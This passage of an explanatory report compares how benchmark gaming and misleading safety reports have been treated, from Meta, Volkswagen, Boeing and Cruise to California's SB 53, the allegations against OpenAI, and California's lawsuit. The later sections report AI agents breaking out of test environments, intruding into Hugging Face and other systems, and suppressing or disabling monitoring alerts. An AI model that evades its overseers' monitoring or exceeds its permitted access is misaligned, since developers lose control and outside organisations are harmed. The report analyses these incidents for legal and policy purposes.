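Meta partly disclosed this. It described the ranked model as an "experimental chat version" optimised for conversation in the fine print of its announcement, according to a report by The Verge in the AI Incident Database. The model's name on the leaderboard also ended in "Experimental". Even so, many readers would have assumed that the score belonged to the model they could download.

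LMArena decided the matter within days. In a statement reproduced by the programmer Simon Willison (2025), it said that Meta's interpretation of its policy "did not match what we expect from model providers" and that Meta should have made the customisation clearer. This judgement was milder than a finding of a breach because, as heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes, LMArena's rules did not specifically forbid customised versions.

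LMArena published more than 2,000 of the comparisons, added the public version to the leaderboard and promised to update its policies, but did not ban Meta. In the comparisons, the special version wrote longer answers with more formatting and frequent emoticons (The Decoder 2025). The correction itself penalized Meta, because the public version ranked below several older rivals, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, according to the newsletter AiNews.

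### The dispute over private testing

Later that month, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) criticized the leaderboard more broadly, arguing that LMArena let a few large companies test many models privately and publish only the best score.

The researchers combined data on 2 million comparisons, covering 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. To find private models, they collected a random sample of comparisons from January to March 2025 and worked out which company had supplied each unnamed model. They counted 27 private models from Meta and ten from Google, but none from academic laboratories. They found another 16 from Meta on a separate leaderboard for images, bringing Meta's total to 43.

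Picking the best of several scores can raise a ranking through luck alone. Each score depends partly on which users happened to vote and what they asked, so the highest is likely to have benefited from luck. If the scores follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ (a measure of their spread), the best of ten will be about 1.54σ above the average, and the best of 20 about 1.87σ above it.

The size of the advantage therefore depends on σ. Singh and colleagues report two inconsistent results from their simulations. In one passage, ten models give a gain of about 100 points, which implies a σ of about 65 points. In another, 20 models give a gain of about 50 points, which implies a σ of about 27. Arena replied that the researchers had chosen the spread arbitrarily, and put the real effect at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. On the usual scale for such ratings, a 100-point lead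 means winning about 64% of comparisons, and an 11-point lead just under 52%.

As an experiment, the researchers also entered two identical copies of one model on the live leaderboard. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

Arena replied that the margins of error for the identical copies overlapped, so the gap was ordinary statistical noise. That is fair, but it does not address the complaint, because a company that can choose between two noisy scores will choose the higher one. Arena's stronger argument is that users keep voting after a model's release, and the new votes gradually correct a score that was too high by luck. This protects people who check the leaderboard months later more than those who read the score in a launch announcement.

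Both sides had an interest in the outcome. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, an AI company with its own models on the leaderboard, and Arena was defending its reputation. Arena denied favouring large companies. It said its policy on testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and that any provider could submit as many models as its capacity allowed.

Private testing did not break the leaderboard's rules, so it does not count as competitive rule-breaking. Arena said it would state explicitly that all providers could test several versions. If a company had tested more than ten models at once, Arena also planned to mark scores as provisional until 2,000 new votes came in. Its plans did not include stopping companies from withdrawing scores, which was the researchers' first recommendation.

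### Volkswagen's emissions software

Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the United States with software that detected official emissions tests from signs such as steering wheel position, speed and how long the engine had been running. The software turned the pollution controls fully on during a test and reduced them on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs.

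Researchers at West Virginia University published road tests in 2014 that showed high emissions. When regulators asked for an explanation, Volkswagen blamed technical problems and offered a recall. It admitted the existence of the software in September 2015, after regulators threatened to withhold approval for its next diesel models.

Public authorities made the decision in this case. The Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of violating the Clean Air Act, and the Department of Justice brought criminal charges. In 2017 the company pleaded guilty to three crimes: conspiracy to defraud the United States and Volkswagen's American customers and to violate the Clean Air Act; obstruction of justice, because employees had destroyed documents; and importing cars by means of false statements.

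Prosecutors could treat Volkswagen's conduct as ordinary fraud because the company had deceived people to sell them about 590,000 cars. Volkswagen paid a criminal penalty of $2.8 billion and civil penalties of $1.5 billion, and had to accept an independent monitor. One manager, Oliver Schmidt, was sentenced to seven years in prison. The FTC also treated the conduct as a deceptive practice, suing over the company's "clean diesel" advertising.

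Volkswagen and Meta both presented a product that performed better in tests than the version people used. But Volkswagen had to pass its test before it could legally sell the cars, and it lied when regulators questioned the results. Meta entered a voluntary ranking with vague rules, and it disclosed the difference, though not prominently. If an AI developer gave outside evaluators a different model from the one it planned to release, the case could resemble either of these.

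### Boeing and the 737 MAX

Boeing's 737 MAX aircraft had a flight-control system called MCAS that could push the nose down without any action by the pilots. Boeing designed it for rare high-speed conditions but later extended it to lower speeds. In a 2021 agreement with prosecutors, the company admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, about this change. The FAA group they misled was deciding how much training pilots would need, and it left MCAS out of its report. Two 737 MAX crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people.

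The Department of Justice charged Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the United States, as FlyMag's *Boeing Avoids Trial as Texas Judge Dismisses MAX Felony Case* explains. This offence covers an agreement between two or more people to obstruct a federal agency's work by deceit, even if they do not want its money or property. "Defraud" has a broader meaning here than in the wire fraud statute, so the offence can cover some lies to regulators that wire fraud does not.

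Under the 2021 agreement, prosecutors postponed the case and would have dropped it if Boeing had kept its promises for three years. Boeing agreed to pay about $2.5 billion, most of it as compensation to airlines. Although the company had admitted that its employees deceived the FAA, a jury in 2022 acquitted Mark Forkner, one of the two technical pilots, of wire fraud.

In May 2024 prosecutors said Boeing had broken the agreement by failing to set up an adequate compliance programme. Boeing agreed to plead guilty that July, but in December Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the deal, partly because of a diversity provision for choosing the independent monitor. Some of the victims' families had opposed the deal because they wanted a public trial and heavier punishment. According to Fortune (2025), the delay helped Boeing. The company and the government spent six months renegotiating, and by late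 May 2025 the government had dropped both the plea and the charge.

Under the new deal, a non-prosecution agreement, Boeing would pay or invest more than $1.1 billion, including another $445 million for the families, and would avoid a conviction that could have threatened its status as a federal contractor (Fortune 2025). It could also choose its own compliance consultant (Fortune 2025). The agreement required Boeing to admit that it had conspired to obstruct the FAA, according to Flying's *Judge Approves DOJ's Motion to Drop Case Against Boeing*.

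O'Connor dismissed the case on 6 November 2025. He wrote that the agreement "fails to secure the necessary accountability" for the safety of air travellers (Claims Journal, *Boeing Avoids US Criminal Charge in 737 Max Jet Crash Case*, 2025), but concluded that he could not refuse the government's request just because he disagreed with it (FlightGlobal). The defence lawyer Jonathan Sack sees the case as an example of prosecutors' broad discretion, which judges have little power to review (*Boeing DPA Drama Comes To A Close*, Sack 2025).

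Boeing's legal position changed repeatedly between 2021 and 2025, although the deception had ended years earlier. Boeing admitted the deception but has not been convicted.

### Cruise's crash report

Cruise, General Motors' subsidiary, operated driverless taxis in San Francisco. It is the nearest precedent for an AI developer because it had a legal duty to report safety incidents involving an AI system and left out the most important fact.

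On the night of 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise vehicle, which ran over her and stopped. The Cruise vehicle failed to detect her underneath, tried to pull over, and dragged her about 20 feet (six metres).

Cruise had to report the crash within a day to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator for road vehicles. NHTSA's form included a request for a description of what happened before, during and after the crash. Cruise left the dragging out of its first report and its second, which it submitted on 11 October. It first described the dragging in a report on 3 November, according to NHTSA's *Consent Order*.

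But Cruise did give NHTSA the evidence. In a video call the morning after the crash, employees tried to show a recording, but technical problems stopped the part with the dragging from playing. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* adds that Cruise gave NHTSA a copy that same day. According to the consent order, the agency received the video before the first written report.

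Four authorities acted on the incident:

| Authority | Complaint | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), October 2023 | The vehicles were unsafe, and Cruise had misrepresented safety information | Immediate suspension of its permits for public driverless service and driverless testing |
| California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), June 2024 | Incomplete information and misleading public comments | Settlement for $112,500 |
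| NHTSA, September 2024 | Two reports omitted material information that Cruise knew | $1.5 million penalty and at least two years of extra oversight |
| Federal prosecutors, November 2024 | Cruise provided a false record, intending to influence an investigation | $500,000 fine and a three-year deferred prosecution agreement |

The California DMV acted first. In its order, a copy of which is in the CPUC's files, it complained that Cruise had not mentioned the attempt to pull over when the two met on 3 October, and said this omission had hindered its ability to judge whether the vehicles were safe. The *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* gave the vehicles' performance as a separate reason for the suspension, so it was not solely a punishment for misreporting.

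The CPUC, which regulates taxi services, had received a similar account. According to a declaration by one of its staff (CPUC 2023), a Cruise employee said by telephone that the vehicle had stopped immediately and contacted remote assistance. The employee did not mention that the vehicle had then driven on with the pedestrian underneath.

CPUC's *Joint Assigned Commissioner's and Assigned Administrative Law Judge's Ruling* (2023) ordered Cruise to explain why it should not be punished. Cruise offered $75,000. In a later ruling, CPUC asked why Cruise should not pay $112,500, or $7,500 for each of the 15 days the commission had lacked the full details. Cruise agreed to that sum, and the commission accepted the settlement on 20 June 2024 (CPUC 2024). Claims Journal (2024) calls this the maximum penalty, although the ruling also mentioned other penalty provisions.

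**Federal civil outcome.** NHTSA asserted that Cruise knew about the dragging when it filed both incomplete reports. Cruise had to pay the penalty, submit a plan for better reporting and meet with the agency every 90 days. It also had to report regularly on its software updates, traffic violations and the measures it used to judge safety. A regulator could impose similar duties on an AI developer whose safety reports it no longer trusted.

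Prosecutors charged Cruise under the law against false records in federal investigations, which does not require an attempt to obtain money or property. Cruise admitted the offence in an agreement that lets prosecutors pursue the charge if the company breaks its promises within three years.

Prosecutors justified this relatively lenient result by noting that Cruise had investigated itself and published the findings, shared privileged documents, made witnesses available and parted with the employees it held responsible. Cruise received credit for cooperating even though it had offered to do so only after learning that the government was investigating.

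Cruise might have argued that it could not have meant to hide something it had already shown the agency on video. The failed playback might innocently explain the omission in the meeting, but it does not explain why two written reports also left out the dragging. Cruise admitted the charge, so no court had to decide how much the video mattered. An AI developer should therefore not assume that handing over complete test logs will excuse a misleading summary.

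The three payments came to just over $2.1 million. The suspension probably hurt Cruise more, because it immediately stopped the company's driverless service in California.

### Which features predict the label?

| Case | Label and outcome | Public authority misled? | Concealment | Danger to life | Technical complexity | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baidu | Breach of contest rules; request to stay out for 12 months | No | Extra accounts | None | Low | Up to 0.22 percentage points over Google |
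| Red Bull | Procedural breach and minor overspend; $7 million and less testing | No | FIA found no evidence of it | None | High | 0.37% or 1.6% over the cap |
| Meta | Conduct below the organiser's expectations; new ranking and policy changes | No | Disclosure in fine print | None | Moderate | A much higher ranking |
| Volkswagen | Conspiracy, obstruction and false import statements; guilty plea | Yes | False explanations and destroyed documents | Indirect, through pollution | High | Sales of about 590,000 cars |
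| Boeing | Charge of conspiracy to defraud the United States, later dropped | Yes | Hidden change to MCAS | 346 deaths | High | Probably large, from reduced pilot training |
| Cruise | False record; deferred prosecution | Yes | Omission from reports, but video supplied | One injured pedestrian | Low | None measured |

The two groups differ in whether the company deceived a public authority. Volkswagen, Boeing and Cruise all misled a government agency, while the other three companies dealt with private organisers. This is partly because private organisers cannot prosecute anyone, and laws such as section 1001 cover only false statements made to the government. The new laws on frontier AI require developers to report to governments, which makes a false safety report more like Cruise's crash report than Baidu's contest entry.

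**Concealment** is a less reliable guide to how a case is classified. Baidu's team used at least 30 accounts and faced only a contest sanction, whereas Cruise supplied the video and still faced a criminal charge. It seems to have more influence on how severe the response is. Volkswagen employees destroyed documents, which led to a separate obstruction charge. The FIA mentioned the lack of wilful concealment when explaining why it had offered Red Bull a settlement.

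**Danger to life** also fits the pattern, although the risk from Volkswagen's cars was spread across the population. None of the offences charged requires proof that anyone was hurt, so serious harm probably matters because it attracts investigators and makes prosecutors less willing to accept a correction. Cruise also had to add missing details to four other crash reports, all about low-speed crashes without severe injuries. NHTSA accepted the amended reports, and the criminal charge concerned only the October crash. But the omissions in those four reports may have been less deliberate, so the difference in treatment does not prove that the injury was decisive.

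Technical complexity does not predict how a case is classified. Volkswagen's deception required sophisticated engineering, while Cruise left out a fact anyone could understand, that its car had dragged a pedestrian. Red Bull's accounts were complicated, but its case was handled within the sport. Complexity can still make an honest mistake more believable, as it did for Red Bull.

**The size of the gain** does not separate the groups either. Volkswagen sold hundreds of thousands of cars through its deception, but nobody has shown that Cruise gained anything measurable from its omission. Size can affect the penalty, and Formula One's rules also use it to grade overspends. For AI developers, a small error in a safety score is therefore not automatically harmless, especially if it moves the result across a danger threshold.

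These six cases show a pattern but cannot prove a rule, because they are famous cases rather than a random sample and all three prosecutions took place in the United States. They also leave out companies that gave a regulator a misleading report, quietly corrected it and heard nothing more. None of the prosecuted companies went to trial. Volkswagen pleaded guilty, while Boeing and Cruise made agreements that spared them a conviction, so the final labels partly reflect what the companies and prosecutors were willing to accept.

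## How do the American state laws on frontier AI treat a false safety statement?

The authorities that dealt with Volkswagen, Boeing and Cruise relied on laws written before frontier models existed. Three American states now have laws specifically about their safety. California's SB 53 took effect at the start of 2026, New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and Illinois passed SB 315 in 2026. All three cover transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, as the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) notes.

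A developer can violate California's SB 53 by making a false statement about severe risks or by failing to do what it promised in its own safety framework. The law excuses a false statement if it was a reasonable mistake made in good faith, but this exception does not cover a failure to follow the framework. The main allegations against OpenAI under SB 53 therefore depend more on what the company had committed to do than on whether it told the truth.

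### What California makes developers publish

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) places its main duties on "large frontier developers". These companies have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations, and together with their affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

Each of these companies must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework. The framework must describe how the company approaches ten subjects, including the thresholds at which it considers a model dangerous, the safeguards it then applies, its use of outside evaluators and the risks of using its models internally. The company must review the framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and justify the change.

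The words "comply with" make a company's promises legally binding, but the company still chooses what to promise. The law sets no particular standard for these promises, as the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) explains. One developer might promise an outside test before every release, while another promises one "where appropriate". If both release a model without an outside test, only the first has clearly broken the law.

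The framework only has to cover catastrophic risk. SB 53 defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve one of three things:

- expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- a cyberattack, murder, assault, extortion or theft that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight
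- a model evading the control of its developer or user

A developer must also publish a transparency report by the day it releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified one. A system card can serve as this report. Large developers must summarise the catastrophic risk assessments done under their framework, the results, and how far outside evaluators took part. Developers above the compute threshold but below the revenue threshold need only give basic details, such as the release date and intended uses.

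Companies don't have to publish a report on models they use only internally. Instead, large developers send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months.

### The ban on false statements

SB 53 prohibits every frontier developer from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from its models or about how it manages that risk. The law also prohibits large developers from making such statements about whether they have implemented and complied with their frameworks.

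A false claim could break the ban whether it appears in a system card, an interview or a confidential filing. But the claim has to concern catastrophic risk. An inflated score on a coding benchmark, for example, usually doesn't, and neither does a false claim that a chatbot is suitable for children, so other laws have to deal with those.

The law exempts a statement only if the developer made it in good faith and it was "reasonable under the circumstances". A company that sincerely believed its claim but published it without making obvious checks is not exempt, so the standard resembles negligence more than fraud.

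In the earlier example, a developer's system card left out the one test run in ten that crossed its danger threshold. If staff overlooked the run because of an isolated filing error, the company acted in good faith and perhaps reasonably. If nobody had ever compared the number of runs with the number of logs, the same sincere mistake might be unreasonable and therefore unlawful. A manager who knowingly hid a valid run could not use the exception.

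SB 53 leaves two questions to the courts. It does not define "materially", and a result that would alarm a regulator may mean little to a customer. It also does not specify whether the Attorney General must disprove good faith or the developer must prove it. The burden of proof could decide a close case, since most of the evidence about what the developer knew is in its own files.

Developers may redact published documents where necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe the kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow. They must also keep the full text for five years. A company can therefore lawfully publish "we have removed the details of this biological test for public safety reasons". If it deletes an embarrassing result without marking the gap, readers may wrongly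 assume that the summary is complete. Investigators can compare the public version with the retained copy.

### Incident reports and penalties

Frontier developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If they find that an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. A developer that learns more after its first report may file an amended one, which lets it openly correct an early mistake.

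The Attorney General can seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation from a large developer, depending on severity. Nobody else can sue for this penalty, so a watchdog group that believes a company has broken the law can only publicise its case and ask the Attorney General to act.

| Duty under SB 53 | Who owes it | Does reasonable good faith excuse a breach? |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a framework and comply with it | Large frontier developers | No, although it might reduce the penalty |
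| Summarise risk assessments and results for each new model | Large frontier developers | No, although it might reduce the penalty |
| Make no materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk | All frontier developers | Yes |
| Report critical safety incidents | All frontier developers | No, but the developer may amend its report |

SB 53's penalty clause covers only large developers, but two of the duties in the table also apply to smaller ones. A company with little revenue that trains a very large model and lies about the model's dangers would violate SB 53 but owe no penalty under that clause, so the state would have to use another law to penalize it.

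The meaning of "per violation" is also unsettled. If a developer repeats one false result in a system card, a blog post and a filing, a court could count one violation or three.

### How the wording changed during drafting

SB 53 followed SB 1047, a broader bill that state senator Scott Wiener introduced in 2024. Early versions of SB 1047 would have required developers to certify their compliance under penalty of perjury, so a knowing lie in a certificate could have been a crime. Start-up founders and investors objected that developers might go to prison. Wiener replied that perjury requires a deliberate lie, but in August 2024 he replaced the criminal penalty with civil ones.

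Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047. Eight of California's members of Congress had intervened against it, an unusual step for a state bill, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). Newsom then appointed the working group whose report on frontier AI policy became the basis for SB 53.

When the Assembly's privacy committee first approved SB 53, the maximum penalty was $10 million and the ban on false statements had no good-faith exception. By September 2025, lawmakers had changed the maximum penalty and added a good-faith exception. They had also dropped independent audits that would have started in 2030, moved assessments of internal use from public reports to confidential filings, and limited some categories of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm.

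The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection attributes these changes to "opposition concerns" but does not link each one to a particular opponent. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed the bill, while the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association opposed it unless amended. Anthropic supported it. *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) describes the law as weakened after technology industry lobbying.

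In an August 2025 letter, OpenAI (2025) urged California to rely on national and international arrangements, such as the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the European code of practice. It argued that some tests need sensitive information and security expertise that a state lacks. SB 53 makes a small concession of this kind. The Office of Emergency Services may designate equivalent federal rules on incident reporting, which developers may then follow instead of the state's.

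The good-faith exception is defensible because statements about catastrophic risk are often forecasts based on immature tests. A developer penalized for every sincere forecast that later proved wrong would have a reason to publish as little as possible. The lower penalty is harder to defend on that ground because it also applies to deliberate lies.

The drafting changes made the rule more lenient in one way and stricter in another. The final version of SB 53 carries much lighter penalties than the severe ones in a perjury clause, but it also covers careless statements. Perjury applies only if prosecutors can prove that someone knowingly lied.

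### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed Assemblymember Alex Bores's RAISE Act in June 2025. The version it passed prohibited large developers from *knowingly* making false or materially misleading statements or omissions related to the documents the act required. The maximum penalties were $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after the legislature agreed to amendments that brought it close to California's SB 53. The amendments lowered the maximum penalty to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The state's attorney general can sue over false statements as well as missing reports. Because the two laws are so similar, a New York court would probably ask whether a false statement was reasonable and made in good faith, rather than whether the developer knew it was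 false. That would make violations easier to prove than under the June 2025 version.

Illinois differs most on audits. Its SB 315, by state representative Daniel Didech, is the first US law to require third-party safety auditors, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026).

An audit can also provide evidence of a developer's state of mind. If an auditor warns a developer that its tests missed a dangerous ability, and the developer then publishes a claim that the model lacks it, the developer will find it hard to argue that the claim was reasonable. A favourable audit would help an honest developer show that its claim was reasonable. California and New York do not require audits, so their Attorneys General may have only the company's own records as evidence.

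### The allegation over GPT-5.3-Codex

The Midas Project, a non-profit watchdog founded by Tyler Johnston, has made the most detailed public allegations under SB 53. The first allegation concerns GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model OpenAI released in February 2026. It was the first model OpenAI classified as "High" capability in cybersecurity under its main safety framework, the Preparedness Framework.

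That framework requires special safeguards for models with high cybersecurity risk, according to Fortune (2026). The safeguards are meant to prevent a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its true capabilities. The Midas Project said OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place before releasing GPT-5.3-Codex.

OpenAI replied that the watchdog had misread the framework, although it conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". In the safety report published with the model, it had tried to clarify that the extra safeguards were necessary only when high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI said its testing had not shown that GPT-5.3-Codex had this ability.

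The dispute is mainly about whether OpenAI followed its own framework. OpenAI did not need the missing safeguards if its interpretation is correct and the model lacked long-range autonomy. If the Midas Project's interpretation is correct, OpenAI broke its own rule, and its sincere belief in a different reading would not excuse it, because the good-faith exception covers only statements.

An ambiguous rule is still harder to enforce, because the Attorney General would have to show what OpenAI had promised before showing that it broke the promise. A court might be reluctant to punish a company for choosing one of two plausible readings. But OpenAI wrote the rule, and SB 53 instructs courts to interpret the act liberally to achieve its purposes. The duty to comply would also mean little if a developer could always resolve ambiguities in its own favour on the day of a release.

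Much depends on whether the safety report explained the existing rule or changed it. If the change was material, OpenAI would have had to publish a modified framework and justify the change within 30 days. That safeguard is limited, because SB 53 lets a developer change its framework first and tell the public afterwards.

The allegation about GPT-5.3-Codex may also be weak because it assumes that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework was legally binding under SB 53 in February 2026. OpenAI did not publish its Frontier Governance Framework, the document it wrote for SB 53 and the European rules, until May 2026. If the Preparedness Framework was not binding, the question is whether OpenAI had published any compliant framework by February.

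A separate claim about a false statement would have to rely on the wording of OpenAI's safety report. The Midas Project's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* points out that the report's introduction mentioned activating safeguards. Someone who read only that sentence could conclude that every safeguard linked to the "High" classification was in place. But OpenAI explained its narrower interpretation in the same report, so a court reading the whole document might not find the sentence misleading. The explanation is also evidence of good faith, since a company trying to hide the missing safeguards would be unlikely to publish its reason for leaving them out.

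### The missing risk tiers

The Midas Project's later allegation is simpler. In the Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI committed to assessing each new model in four categories: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. It would assign the model a risk tier from one to three in each category, and each tier would require particular safeguards.

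OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that none of the system cards gave a tier in any category. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 at least three times during the year. Johnston said that developers are free to choose their own rules, but that "once you've set the rules, you have to follow through with it".

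OpenAI said it was "confident" that it complied with SB 53. It had assessed the models under the Preparedness Framework, which it called the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. It said the Frontier Governance Framework explains how those practices match specific legal requirements. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* similarly describes itself as a public document that applies relevant parts of the Preparedness Framework to the company's regulatory obligations.

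The reply is stronger for some risks than for others. OpenAI rated Astra "critical" for cybersecurity, the highest level in its Preparedness Framework, so readers learned that the company considered the model dangerous in that respect. Leaving out a cyber tier therefore probably deprived them of little information. But the Midas Project says the framework contains no assessment of loss of control. If that is right, OpenAI had no equivalent rating to offer for one of the three kinds of catastrophic incident in SB 53.

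The allegation could also fail with respect to harmful manipulation. SB 53 defines a frontier AI framework as procedures for managing catastrophic risks, and California's list of those risks does not include harmful manipulation. OpenAI could argue that the category is there to meet the European rules and that a missing tier for it does not violate California law. That argument would be harder to make about loss of control.

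Investigators would need to find out whether OpenAI assigned the tiers internally. If it never did, it failed to comply with its framework, which promised to assess the models in this way. If it assigned them but kept them private, it may have followed that part of the framework and still broken the separate duty to summarise its assessments and their results in the transparency report. The right to redact would be a poor defence unless OpenAI had marked the omission and explained it.

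In both cases the violation would be non-compliance rather than a false statement, because leaving a tier out of a system card is not a claim that the model received one. The omission could mislead readers only if something else in the card implied that OpenAI had completed every assessment in the framework.

SB 53 covers OpenAI's claim to be "confident" in its compliance, because it is a statement about compliance with a framework. If a court later found a breach, the claim would have been wrong but still lawful under the good-faith exception, provided OpenAI sincerely believed it and had reasonable grounds, perhaps after lawyers had compared the two frameworks. The exception would not apply if the staff responsible had told management that nobody had done the required assessments. Without the exception, a developer that denied an allegation would risk a second allegation over the denial.

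The penalty would depend on how a court counted violations. Three releases without tiers could be three violations, with a maximum penalty of $3 million. If each missing tier counted separately, there would be 12 violations and a maximum of $12 million. Excluding harmful manipulation would reduce that to nine violations and $9 million.

Both allegations expose a weakness in a law that enforces companies' own promises. A developer can reduce its legal risk by promising less or writing more vaguely. The Midas Project complains that AI companies write largely inadequate standards and are then judged by them. SB 53 limits how little a developer can promise only by listing the subjects its framework must address.

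### Do the 2026 test incidents count?

The incidents in which OpenAI and Anthropic models entered other organisations' systems raise a different issue. If they were critical safety incidents, the developers had 15 days from discovery to report them to California. The state said that the best-known one, the intrusion at Hugging Face, did not meet the reporting threshold, according to Pho. The definition has four categories:

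1. Unauthorised access to, or theft or alteration of, a frontier model's weights (the numbers that determine how it works), resulting in death or bodily injury.
2. Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised.
3. Death or bodily injury that results when a developer loses control of a model.
4. Deception that a model uses against its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, if it shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased. This does not count if it happens in an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour.

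Nobody is known to have died or suffered bodily injury in the incidents, which rules out the first and third categories. The second category appears to require harm as large as that described in the definition of catastrophic risk. A cyberattack by unsupervised models is the right kind of event, but there is no sign that any of these attacks caused $1 billion of damage.

The fourth category is the most plausible one because it requires no injury or damage. Its exclusion for evaluations covers only those designed to elicit "this behavior", meaning the use of deception against the developer, so it does not rule out everything that happened during a test.

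The exclusion covers a test in which evaluators give a model a fake opportunity to disable its monitoring, to see whether it will do so and lie about it. It probably does not apply if a model disguises its activity from its developer to reach the internet during a capture-the-flag exercise, because the evaluators designed that exercise to test hacking skill, not to produce deception.

The Attorney General would still have to prove the other elements of the category. A model that breaks out of a test environment subverts the developer's controls, but it can do so by exploiting a software flaw without deceiving the developer. Whether the escape showed *materially increased* catastrophic risk is also debatable. One could argue that a model able to break into a real company on its own has shown such an increase, but the developer could answer that it already knew about the ability and was testing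 the model for that reason.

A later disclosure may fit better. In early October, OpenAI reported that agents it had deployed internally were able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). The exclusion for evaluations would matter less here because the disclosure concerned internal use. But the agents would have to have actually used deceptive techniques, not just been able to interfere with monitoring, and the increase in catastrophic risk would again need proof.

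In August, OpenAI asked California to amend SB 53 to cover models under training or evaluation (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). The definition of a critical safety incident already extends beyond released models, and the state's reporting form must include a question about whether an incident involved internal use. Naming training and evaluation in the law would remove doubts about unfinished models. That change alone would not bring a case like Hugging Face within the law, because most of the definition would still require death, injury or enormous damage. Lawmakers added that requirement to some categories when they narrowed the bill in 2025.

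California did not consider the Hugging Face intrusion reportable, so on the state's interpretation OpenAI did not violate the 15-day rule by not reporting it. Even when a developer has no duty to report an incident, it could still violate SB 53's ban on false statements by publishing a false claim that its controls against catastrophic cyberattacks had worked.

### What the Attorney General has done

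California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, announced a formal investigation into the Hugging Face incident in September 2026. At the start of October, his office served an investigative subpoena on OpenAI as part of a broader inquiry into cybersecurity incidents involving the company and its models. Bonta said he was also monitoring the AI industry's compliance with California law (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026).

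On 16 November, Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* reports that it was the first lawsuit by a state over the cyberattacks. The caption of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law, not SB 53.

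Suing under the consumer law makes sense because Bonta is asking the court to make OpenAI change its practices and give up profits from the allegedly risky ones, while SB 53's enforcement clause provides only for civil penalties. The consumer law also covers misleading statements about ordinary safety, so the state does not have to connect each statement to a catastrophe.

Some of the lawsuit's allegations nevertheless resemble both kinds of violation under SB 53. Bonta alleges that OpenAI failed to follow its internal policies, which is similar to breaking a framework. He also alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it conducted experimental tests under strict control and constant oversight, although in the weeks before the attack it had "ignored or missed" signs that agents were escaping.

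Under SB 53, if the people making the assurances knew about the signs and ignored them, they were not acting in good faith. If OpenAI missed the signs, the assurances may have been sincere, and the case would depend on whether it was reasonable to give those assurances without better monitoring. The state would also have to show that the assurances concerned catastrophic risk or compliance with the framework.

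Bonta also accuses OpenAI of obstructing his investigation. According to the complaint, the company admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but refused to give details of all the incidents. It allegedly answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen communications. SB 53 would not justify those redactions, because its right to redact covers only documents that developers publish under the act.

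OpenAI disputes this account. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that the company had engaged constructively with the Attorney General's office and had published technical and independent reports since the Hugging Face incident. He said the lawsuit appeared to single out OpenAI for a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified.

As of early December 2026, no court is known to have ruled on Bonta's allegations. He is also not known to have taken public enforcement action over GPT-5.3-Codex or the missing risk tiers, so the Midas Project's claims remain allegations by a private group.

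## How does the European Union punish misleading information from AI developers?

A developer that misleads the European Union's authorities about its models can break EU law even if the models are safe. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, can fine the developer without proving fraud, because negligence is enough. This power comes from the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, and took effect on 2 August 2026. By early December the Commission had sent formal questions to OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers, but it had announced no formal proceedings and is not known to have fined anyone under these rules.

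### What developers must document

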